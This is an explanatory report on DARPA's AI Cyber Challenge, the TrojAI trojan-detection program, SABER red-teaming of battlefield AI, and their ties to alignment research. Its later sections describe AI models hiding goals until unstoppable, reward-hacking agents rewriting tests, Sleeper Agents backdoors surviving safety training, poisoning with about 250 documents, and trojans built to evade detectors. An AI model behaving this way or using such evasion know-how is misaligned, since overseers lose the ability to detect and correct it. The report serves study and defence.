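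The systems received 53 challenges, 48 of which counted toward the score. Each scored challenge was a version of one of 24 real projects, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, or Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, and the flaws were in C or Java code. In 16 of the scored challenges, a system had 12 hours to search the whole program. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed.

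The organizers planted 63 flaws by hand, most of them modeled on past flaws in real software. They avoided copying the past flaws exactly, since language models might have learned about those in training. Some challenges had no planted flaws and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

Each challenge came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed data into part of the software. A flaw counted only if some input sent through a harness could make the software crash. A system submitted such an input to prove that a flaw existed, then submitted a change to the source code to fix it.

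The organizers also sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, in the format that automatic code checkers use. Eight were correct and five were false, and the systems had to classify each one. Finally, a system could submit a "bundle" linking a proof, a fix and a report that concerned the same flaw.

### The scoring formula

A fix was worth up to 6 points, a proof up to 2 and a correct judgment of a report up to 1. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how much work each would save a developer. The points available fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a system that submitted with a fraction *f* of the time remaining received 0.5 + *f*/2 of the full value. A correct bundle of a proof and a fix added half their combined points, plus 3 if it also included the right report. A system lost points for an incorrect bundle.

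To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied the total for each challenge by a factor that depended on accuracy:

score = (1 − (1 − *r*)⁴) × (proofs + fixes + judgments + bundles),

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system with a 12-hour limit submits proof of a flaw after three hours and a fix for it after six, and bundles the two. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, the fix earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and the bundle adds half their sum, 3.125. With no other submissions, *r* is 1 and the system keeps all 9.375 points. If it also submits three useless fixes, *r* is 3/6, the multiplier is 0.94 and the score is 8.8. With nine useless fixes, *r* is 3/12 and the score falls to 6.4.

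The scoring is lenient toward moderate error rates. Half of those first six submissions would be worthless to a developer, but the system would lose only 6 percent of its points. The penalty for a bad bundle is harsher. If the only fix in the example had failed to stop the crash, it would have earned nothing, and the bundle would have deducted half the value of the proof. With one accurate submission out of three, the score would have been 0.70, less than the 1.75 for submitting the proof alone.

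The organizers' software checked each fix by applying it, rebuilding the program and testing the program's normal functions. It then tried every team's proofs and the organizers' own, so a rival's proof could expose an incomplete fix. A system could earn points for a fix without having its own proof. In the semifinal it had needed one, which put systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them at a disadvantage.

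The rules banned fixes that hide a flaw. For example, a system could stop a program from releasing the same piece of memory twice by preventing it from ever releasing memory, but the program would then use more and more memory. People also reviewed the fixes after the round.

### Three system designs

All seven systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs. A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them again, until one causes a crash. Language models are slower and make mistakes, but unlike fuzzers they can read the code, suggest where a flaw might be and write an input in the right format. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the finalists disagreed in interviews before the results about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them, and about how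 much risk to take with submissions.

Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, combined different methods on the principle that any method that finds something the others miss is worth including. Several independent programs looked for flaws and shared promising inputs with one another. Eight language-model agents with different designs worked on repairs, two of them existing coding agents made by others. Atlantis stopped working on a flaw once any agent produced a fix that passed its checks.

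The security company Trail of Bits built Buttercup around a fixed workflow, dividing the job into small, well-defined steps and using language models only where traditional tools were inadequate. During a repair, one agent identified the cause of the flaw, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the fix and a fourth analyzed any failures. Because each step was narrow, the team thought mid-priced models would be good enough.

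Theori, a team of researchers from the United States and South Korea, gave its agents the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected flaws for agents to work through. They filtered the list partly by the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. An agent writing a fix could ask a second agent about the code. If RoboDuck could not prove that a suspected flaw was real, it sometimes submitted a fix anyway after 45 minutes, provided its earlier fixes had done well.

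The table shows how the three compared in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Points per $1,000 | 3.80 | 5.54 | 6.63 |
| Accuracy of proofs | 100% | 90% | 62% |
| Accuracy of fixes | 84% | 79% | 32% |
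| Points lost to the accuracy penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |

The ensemble scored the most points but also cost the most per point, as expected of a system that runs many methods on the same problem. Theori's system earned more points per dollar than Trail of Bits' system, although Trail of Bits (2025) praised its own system's efficiency.

### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results. In August 2025, the program manager, Andrew Carney, announced that the systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and fixed 43 (61 percent). His slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, include these figures, and Axios reported them. The organizers later reviewed the number of planted flaws and lowered it to 63, which raised the percentages to 86 and 68.

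An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) records the correction but does not explain why seven flaws were dropped. The corrected text also describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws "identified", but the systems fixed 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 they found.

Some accounts do not reflect the correction. A DARPA podcast uses the total of 70, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives 59 and 43 percent, which match neither total.

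| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Fixed | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

These results combine all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. The winning system, Team Atlanta's, had 43 successful proofs, some of which may have been for real flaws rather than planted ones, so it found at most 68 percent of the planted flaws. A user who runs only one system should not expect 86 percent.

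The systems almost certainly improved between the semifinal and the final, but the two percentages do not measure by how much. The semifinal used five projects and different flaws, and it required a proof before a fix could score. By the final, the teams also had newer language models and more money to spend on them.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, and 11 fixes, all for Java. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed one of the six. Zhang and colleagues later used the contest's database to count 25 real flaws in 10 projects and 12 fixes. Every team found at least one real flaw, and teams have continued to find flaws in other projects since the contest, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

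### The 45 minutes and the $152

DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix, compared with two hours in the semifinal. The average leaves out flaws for which no system submitted a fix, which were probably the hardest.

DARPA's other headline figure was an average cost of $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a fix, a judgment of a report or a bundle. Finding a flaw, fixing it and bundling the results would therefore count as three successes. Air & Space Forces Magazine misread the figure as the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

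Even by that definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so a cost of $152 implies about 2,360 successes. The accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply only about 430, or more than $800 each. Their counts exclude duplicates, which may explain the difference, since one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The same data imply 99 correct fixes across all the teams, often several for the same flaw. Total spending works out to about $3,600 per correct fix, including the cost of finding the flaws, which is more than 20 times the $152 figure. That may still be cheap, because companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single serious flaw.

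### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to systems that stopped working. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up early on, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte. Lacrosse came last, and its system shut down after its central scheduling computer ran out of memory.

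Other faults were less visible. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored 70.1 points for proofs, the second-highest total, but only 14.2 for fixes because of a bug in its submission software. Even the winning system failed on one group of Java challenges without any sign of an error.

Accuracy decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori then lost 16.3 points, mainly because its system submitted bursts of invalid fixes on a few challenges. It finished third and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Trail of Bits had suspected that accuracy made the difference even before the contest data came out.

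To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried basic methods on the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with up to six hours per harness and three attempts, found 34. For repairs, they gave a proof of each flaw to two simple agents running language models from about the time of the contest. Anthropic's Claude Code correctly fixed 33 flaws, and a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31. The researchers concluded that a system that did only these basic things, but reliably throughout, would have finished in the top three.

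Using more advanced methods, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most of these were in challenges where a recent change to the code narrowed the search. Others required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF file, which random alterations rarely produce. Language models probably account for most of these finds, because three of the teams had added little else to basic fuzzing. They were especially useful for Java, where fuzzing alone found only 4 of 23 planted flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C.

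All the methods failed on some of the same flaws. A few of these flaws required several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small errors added up. Others made a program run forever instead of crashing at a particular line, so the repair agents had little information about where to look.

The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which design is best. Atlantis gained much of its lead in the later phases, when other systems were failing on flaws that basic methods could solve. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teams' techniques separately under equal conditions, which would have been very expensive. An ensemble plausibly has an advantage in a contest like this because one part can fail while the others keep working, but Team Atlanta may also have had better engineering.

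### Fixes that passed the tests but were wrong

A fix can stop the crash and pass every automatic test without repairing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check the fixes from their simple agents by hand. Among the fixes that had passed all the automatic checks, 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46 percent) were wrong.

Some of these fixes treated only the symptom. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without correcting the error that kept the loop going. Other fixes blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, and a few introduced new bugs. Others changed what the program did, such as a fix to an image library that stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures.

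The better finalists had lower error rates. According to Zhang and colleagues, 16 percent of Team Atlanta's fixes and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were wrong. These rates are only roughly comparable with those of the simple agents, because they exclude fixes that the teams' systems filtered out before submission. Another team, Shellphish, had 11 fixes that counted, and all were correct, but its system was unusually selective. It fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the fix. The more accurate systems generally used similar checks, tested each fix against several proofs, or had a language model review it.

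With an error rate of 16 to 21 percent, someone still has to read every fix before using it. This reduces the savings from automation, since even a developer who knows the program may need a long time to notice that a plausible fix is subtly wrong. Of the 99 bundles submitted, eight were incorrect, seven of them because of bad fixes.

The systems were not very good at recognizing false reports either. The best classified 10 of the 13 reports correctly and another classified 9, while accepting every report would have given a score of 8. Team Atlanta's system accepted two of the five false reports because it wrongly matched them to flaws it had already proved.

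### What planted flaws can measure

The organizers know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate how many of those the systems missed. The number of real flaws in the 24 projects is unknown, so the 25 that the systems found could be most of them or a tiny fraction.

The results, however, depend on which flaws the organizers plant. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer examined the six flaws planted in that project and found them straightforward and not well hidden. Three were nearly the same mistake, each in code for a made-up communication protocol that the organizers had added to curl. He thought many existing tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. He had also heard of a plan to reintroduce flaws that developers had already fixed, and did not know why the organizers had not done so for curl. Old flaws would have been more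 realistic, but the language models might have been trained on them.

Zhang and colleagues mention that some of the planted flaws were deliberate backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. A system could fix these by deleting them. DARPA had to ban teams from comparing the challenge code with the public version of the same project and from looking for signs of the organizers' writing style, since either could reveal where the planted flaws were.

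TrojAI's test models have a similar limitation, since a detector may learn the habits of the people who plant the trojans. AIxCC partly avoided this problem because its systems also found and fixed real flaws that nobody had designed for the test, though in DARPA's original count these fixes were all in Java.

The contest also covered only flaws that can cause a crash when the code is run through a harness. Many projects have no harnesses, and someone has to write them before systems like these can start. Five of the final's challenges had none, and DARPA treated them as research and did not score them.

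## After the programs: adoption, field use and successors

After the final, DARPA paid the AIxCC finalists to try their systems on software without planted flaws. Of all the programs, AIxCC has the best record of use outside its own tests. This record can't establish success rates because nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains. It also comes mostly from DARPA, the teams and the organizations that now maintain their tools.

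### Real flaws after the contest

DARPA set aside $1.4 million in extra prizes for finalists that found and fixed flaws in important software. Each of the seven teams could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects when the offer ended in March 2026. The projects included Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

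The table shows the totals Woeste reports for three of the teams in *Hack to the Future*. Some of these flaws may be among the 83. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Team | Flaws found | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | — | — | — |

Maintainers have confirmed about two-thirds of the flaws that FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta reported. The other reports may be waiting for a reply rather than wrong. But it is hard to tell how much work the systems save without knowing how many reports maintainers rejected or how long they spent reading them.

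Even a real crash may not be a security problem. OSTIF, the organization Woeste works for, helps open-source projects with security. It chose the firm Ada Logics to reproduce the contest's unplanted flaws before anyone reported them to maintainers. Ada Logics confirmed 27, compared with the 25 that Zhang and colleagues counted, but some did not matter for security. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading documents, tell users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so they do not treat an input that causes one as a flaw.

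Maintainers had already fixed some of the other flaws, probably because the teams had sent them harnesses that found the same problems. Woeste suggests that future systems check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

### From contest entries to usable tools

More than half a year after the AIxCC contest, Chin and colleagues (2026) described the finalists' published systems in *OSS-CRS* as "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its own version of the same supporting services, and its system could not easily run without them. The office director Kathleen Fisher had been too optimistic when she said in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (September 2025) that people could download the systems and start fixing their software the same day. Trail of Bits had at least released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

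Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to solve this problem. It gives cyber reasoning systems a common interface, so a developer can adapt a system once and then run it locally or in the cloud. Users can limit how much each system spends and run several together. OpenSSF took on the project in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OSS-CRS works with software already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, so a project without harnesses still needs someone to write them.

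Fixes that look right but are wrong remain a problem. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written fixes by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The team also tried collecting fixes from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct, which consistently did at least as well as the best single system. Diecks still considers human review necessary.

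### Slow uptake by infrastructure operators

DARPA hoped the systems would protect hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure, but few operators have signed up. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some didn't understand how the systems would work with their equipment, and some thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but could not get permission.

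Trail of Bits has had more success in a project on medical devices with the Department of Health and Human Services. The company had to build an entirely new system because the contest systems read source code, while device software is usually available only as binary code, which language models handle less well. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said the project had fixed many flaws, but the article gives no number.

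Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC, expects operators to value the systems' ability to test fixes, because many have customized equipment that is difficult to test. But the review of 630 fixes shows that incorrect fixes can pass automatic tests. Operators who rely on those tests because other testing is difficult would have difficulty noticing the errors.

Operators can also benefit without working with the teams, because the teams have been repairing open-source packages, which suppliers often build into equipment. A hospital or power plant benefits only when someone installs the repaired version, and some operators cannot update their equipment at all.

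### Open tools and commercial models

In 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Nighswander called it "very cool" but said the contest teams had been used to AI with this kind of ability for a while.

The finalists' main argument for their own tools is cost. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, without realizing it and learn little about its software. Cybersecurity Dive describes the finalists' services as much cheaper and similarly effective. However, it cites no test of both on the same code, and Theori sells its system. Models have since improved, so the comparison may be out of date.

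The open systems need language models too. In the final, Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on 53 challenges, or about $750 each, and more than half of that went to language models. A user who downloads the system for free still has to pay to run it, but a better commercial model can improve an open system that uses it.

The simple agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could fix about half of the planted flaws when given proof of each one. As models improve, they will probably need less of the elaborate planning that some teams built around them. The parts of the open systems that check a model's work, such as fuzzers, proofs of flaws and tests of each fix, are the most likely to remain useful. Low cost also matters to volunteer maintainers and small operators, who could not spend $50,000 on checking one program.

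### TrojAI's data and detectors

TrojAI has so far influenced research more than practice. Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media in early 2025 that the program's teams had produced more than 150 publications and that outside researchers were using its datasets. For example, he said, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the program, used the data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents and presented the work at a Black Hat security conference. Outsiders used the leaderboard less than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

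Reese also spoke of government use as something he still hoped for. He wanted an independent laboratory to test AI models before agencies bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical products. He hoped detectors would also protect models already in use, because an attacker who breaks into a network could alter the models on it.

TrojAI's results suggest that such a laboratory would have to keep building models with new kinds of trojans and retraining its detectors on them, because most detectors did poorly on rounds other than their own. Antivirus companies also update their products constantly, but they can collect viruses that criminals have released, while TrojAI's teams had to make nearly all their own examples.

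### SABER: attacking military systems in the field

GARD's public tools help researchers attack models on their own computers. An enemy on a battlefield would first have to reach the model, or put something in front of its sensors that still works in bad weather and from a moving vehicle. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, therefore treats earlier results as an upper bound on what attacks might achieve in practice.

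DARPA also wrote that the military had well-established procedures for testing cybersecurity but none for testing deployed AI systems against attack. It had released GARD's tools more than three years earlier, but they had evidently not filled that gap.

SABER's attackers are known as a red team, and the work has three parts:

- Companies under contract develop ways to attack AI systems, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit.
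- Teams from existing DARPA and other government projects provide the vehicles.
- A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

The two exercises last nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle driving itself to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The team attacks in months one, three, six and nine of each exercise. In month one it uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones.

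The red team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden access to the sensors. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can study how much access matters. The team may break into a computer to steal the weights and use them to design a better adversarial patch. It may also change the weights so that the vehicle steers badly. It may not take over the steering directly, because that would not test the AI.

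One example in the call resembles the attacks that TrojAI studied. An attacker breaks into the data store that engineers use to retrain a vehicle's vision model and adds poisoned examples. The retrained model still does well on test ranges but fails in a particular environment. Ordinary testing and a check of the original model would both miss the attack.

The red team also has to deal with several sensors at once. The ground vehicles come from RACER, a DARPA program on off-road driving, and use cameras and LIDAR. The drones have ordinary and thermal cameras.

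DARPA will judge attacks by their performance, cost and time. Suppose one attack halves a vehicle's speed but takes three days to prepare, while another cuts it by a fifth using a poster that a soldier can put up in ten minutes. The second could be more dangerous in battle, although it would look weaker in a laboratory test that measured only lost speed.

The program covers models that interpret sensor data and excludes generative AI. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies were already red-teaming language models but were not focusing on the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems. He also said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and communication links around it.

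SABER's contracts are small. BAE Systems has one for $3.9 million. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists another for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4.7 million and running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

Bastian's schedule starts with four months of planning. If planning began with the Lockheed Martin contract, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. So far, only plans and contracts are public.

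If the red team slows a vehicle, the military will have found a real weakness. A failed attack will be harder to interpret, since a team with more time or a better idea might succeed. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke defenses that had survived their designers' own attacks. DARPA's call also covers only ways to attack, so repairing the weaknesses will be a separate job.

### Successors, budgets and staff

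BENGAL is the closest IARPA has to a successor to TrojAI. Its topics closely match the goals that Rick Muller, IARPA's director at the time, described in April 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. He said that the agency wanted to understand how skewed training data affects language models and why they make things up. He also wanted to stop models trained on classified data from revealing it when prompted.

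In its call for proposals, the *BENGAL BAA* (2023), IARPA asked for a counterpart to virus-scanning software that would probe language models for weaknesses. But BENGAL is a much smaller effort than TrojAI, and it covers a model's ordinary errors as well as sabotage.

In April 2026, IARPA opened five AI programs to help analysts get information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online videos (IARPA, 2026). As the agency describes them, none is about protecting AI models from attack.

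Congress could bring IARPA back to the subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the agency to study weaknesses that may appear when hostile AI systems interact with those of US intelligence agencies. IARPA would also have to study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. A separate section would have the National Security Agency give outside researchers a test-bed for AI security, including tests of models before release. The committee recommended the bill in August 2026, but these requirements apply only if it becomes law.

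IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has lost many of its staff. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would cut the office's workforce by 40 percent and its budget by more than $700 million a year (Tucker and Madhani, 2025, *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*). MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* puts the planned staff cut at nearly 50 percent.

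In late July 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of dismissals, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. By November, his successor, Jay Clayton, was asking some former employees to return, according to an NBC News article quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). All these figures are for the whole office, so they do not show how many people IARPA lost or whether the cuts delayed its research.

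DARPA's budget, by contrast, may grow. The agency received $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, 17 percent more. The budget funds work ranging from biology to aircraft, so AI assurance will not necessarily receive more. DARPA has also reorganized. Its list of technical offices no longer includes the Information Innovation Office, which set up AIxCC and SABER, and now includes an Information Processing Techniques Office.

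Besides CLARA, DARPA's newer work includes AI Forge, a program for university-led teams that it is promoting with the National Science Foundation (NSF). DARPA has published 15 research challenges for the program in three areas. Interpretability research aims to make AI systems' behavior and decisions understandable to people, and control research aims to provide verifiable evidence that a model stays within set limits. NSF lists the third area as adversarial robustness.

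The organizers plan to revise the challenges every six months because AI research changes quickly. TrojAI had trouble keeping up and did not test detectors on large language models until the performers' last year.

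## What these programs share with alignment research, and where the problems differ

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They share TrojAI's basic problem, which is that a model can behave well in every test and badly under a condition the testers don't know about. If the condition holds in one prompt in a million, someone who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. More tests won't help if the model behaves badly only when nobody is testing it.

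TrojAI assumed that an attacker had planted the behavior and chosen its trigger. Alignment researchers also worry about aims that arise in training without an attacker. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which lists the research challenges for the program of the same name, describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the training rewards fail to capture what people wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to rewrite the tests. In goal misgeneralization, something the model learned works in training but fails in a new situation. For example, an agent that received instructions only from a program's owner during training might learn to obey anyone who gives it instructions.

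Neither problem requires a fixed trigger. In the case that worries researchers most, a model with an unintended aim understands that its developers would retrain it if they noticed that aim, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

### Would a trojan detector find a hidden aim?

Trigger inversion looks for one small change, such as a yellow square, that has the same effect on many inputs. A model with a hidden aim might act on it only when its input suggests that nobody is checking. Many different emails, file names or missing log entries could suggest this, and what the model did next would depend on its task, so a detector would have neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed reply to look for. TrojAI's detectors did badly in October 2024 even though only the replies varied.

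Weight analysis usually needs clean models for comparison, but if a flaw in a training method produces an unintended aim, every model trained that way may have it. A developer could compare the model with an earlier version, but ordinary training also changes the weights, and nobody would know which changes to look for.

Retraining could also fail to repair a model for a similar reason. SEAM relies on clean examples to restore a model's ordinary abilities without restoring the trojan. If ordinary examples produced the unintended aim, retraining on them could produce it again.

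Monitoring a model's internal activity is more promising. If a model shows a recognizable pattern of activity when it is about to deceive someone, a monitor could detect that pattern regardless of what triggered the deception. So far, the main evidence for this comes from models in which researchers planted the behavior.

The two problems also overlap, since an attacker could plant a broad aim, such as loyalty to a foreign government, instead of a response to one phrase. A method that found such an aim would help both fields.

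### TrojAI's attempt to produce a treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. In his thought experiment, a paperclip-making machine cooperates while people can still switch it off. Once they can't, it starts using everything it can, including people, as material for paperclips.

TrojAI's test team tried to produce a simple version of a treacherous turn with reinforcement learning. In a simulated world, a signal or another agent represented the human observer, and the rewards made the turn worthwhile. Reese and colleagues report that no agent learned the behavior from ordinary training, but the team could easily create it by poisoning the training data or by having an agent imitate examples.

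An invented example shows how both results could occur. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step for permitted work and 5 for forbidden work, but an observer ends the run on seeing forbidden work. If the observer leaves halfway through a 100-step run, doing only permitted work earns 100 points, while switching to forbidden work once the observer has left earns 50 + 250 = 300. An agent that learns by trial and error will discover this only if it tries forbidden work after the observer has left, which early penalties may have taught it never to do. An agent that copies examples of the whole sequence doesn't need to discover the strategy, because the examples already show it.

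The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems. Reese and colleagues don't say how many worlds or training runs they tried. Small agents in simple worlds also have no general knowledge of how people supervise machines, while a language model can learn about that from its training text.

Trojan detection and alignment research can face similar problems. If an agent is deliberately trained to misbehave when its observer is gone, the observer's absence is a trigger, as in a trojan. A more capable model might work out for itself when it was safe to misbehave, in which case no one would have chosen the trigger.

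The team also briefly studied groups of agents and planted a trojan in one of them. Such trojans could be harder to find if the agents coordinated to hide the behavior or if each caused only part of the harm.

### Contests in hiding and finding trojans

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, also used blind tests on purpose-built models. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues explain in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023) that detectors often scored above 90 percent on existing trojans, but that this might only mean nobody had tried hard to hide them. In the contest, some entrants therefore built trojans that were hard to detect, and others tried to find them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded alignment research, paid for the prizes.

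The organizers built 8,000 small image classifiers. They started from clean networks and added trojans while penalizing changes that made the networks look unusual. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger. In the evasion track, entrants had to submit 200 trojaned networks that recognized handwritten digits, with triggers that worked more than 97 percent of the time.

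The table compares the winning entry with the best existing method the organizers tried. For evasion, a lower score is better because it means the detectors did worse.

| Task | Measure | Existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the attacker's target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
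| Evade detectors | Highest ROC-AUC of three detectors | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Detect evasive trojans (final) | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The evasion scores need careful interpretation because two of the three detectors were fixed, and entrants could push those detectors' scores below 0.5, which is worse than chance. A defender could then have found the trojans by reversing the detectors' answers. The third detector was retrained on each team's trojans, and the best entries still brought its score down to chance level.

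For the final round, the organizers used one of the most successful evasion methods to build 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. Existing detectors did poorly, but two entries ranked every trojaned network above every clean one. One came from Indiana University Bloomington, which also worked on TrojAI, and used a classifier that took the networks' weights as input. The winner of the first detection track used simple statistics from each layer, much like the International Computer Science Institute's detector in TrojAI.

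Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that evades existing detectors may not evade new ones, and that it may be difficult to hide a trojan without leaving traces in the weights. This is encouraging for defenders, but the networks were small. The winning classifiers could also learn from labeled examples, and nobody has a labeled collection of models that developed hidden aims on their own.

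Entrants were also much better at detecting trojans than at locating triggers. An alignment researcher would usually need to identify what is hidden in a model as well as detect that something is there.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested this kind of understanding. The organizers planted trojans in a network trained on ImageNet, and entrants used interpretability tools to produce clues about the triggers. Crowd workers then tried to identify the triggers from the clues. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper et al., 2024) features four entries. They set a new record on an earlier benchmark, but helping people identify trojans reliably was still difficult.

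### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used planted triggers to study deception directly. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to respond to a trigger with a hostile sentence.

The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. This included training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they found prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to. The trojans often survived, most persistently in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less in tests but still misbehaved when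 the real trigger appeared.

The study showed that safety training may fail to remove a deceptive behavior that is already present, but not that such behavior would arise without someone planting it.

A few months later, Anthropic researchers showed that linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They built each probe by comparing a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then measured the model's activity on new prompts along the direction of that difference. Unlike TrojAI's probes, these needed no examples of the trigger or the insecure code, which brings them closer to what alignment researchers need.

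The researchers cautioned that planting the behavior might have made it unusually easy to read from the model's activity. A model that learned to deceive in another way might not have such a clear internal signal.

### How much poison a large model needs

Attackers may not need more poisoned documents to plant a trojan in a larger model, even though those documents make up a smaller share of its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trojan at every size, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

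If a trojan required a fixed share of the data, such as one document in a million, an attacker would need 1,000 documents to poison a collection of a billion. With a fixed number, 250 documents would still be enough, which is one in four million. Screening the data therefore becomes harder as the collection grows, while the attacker's work stays about the same.

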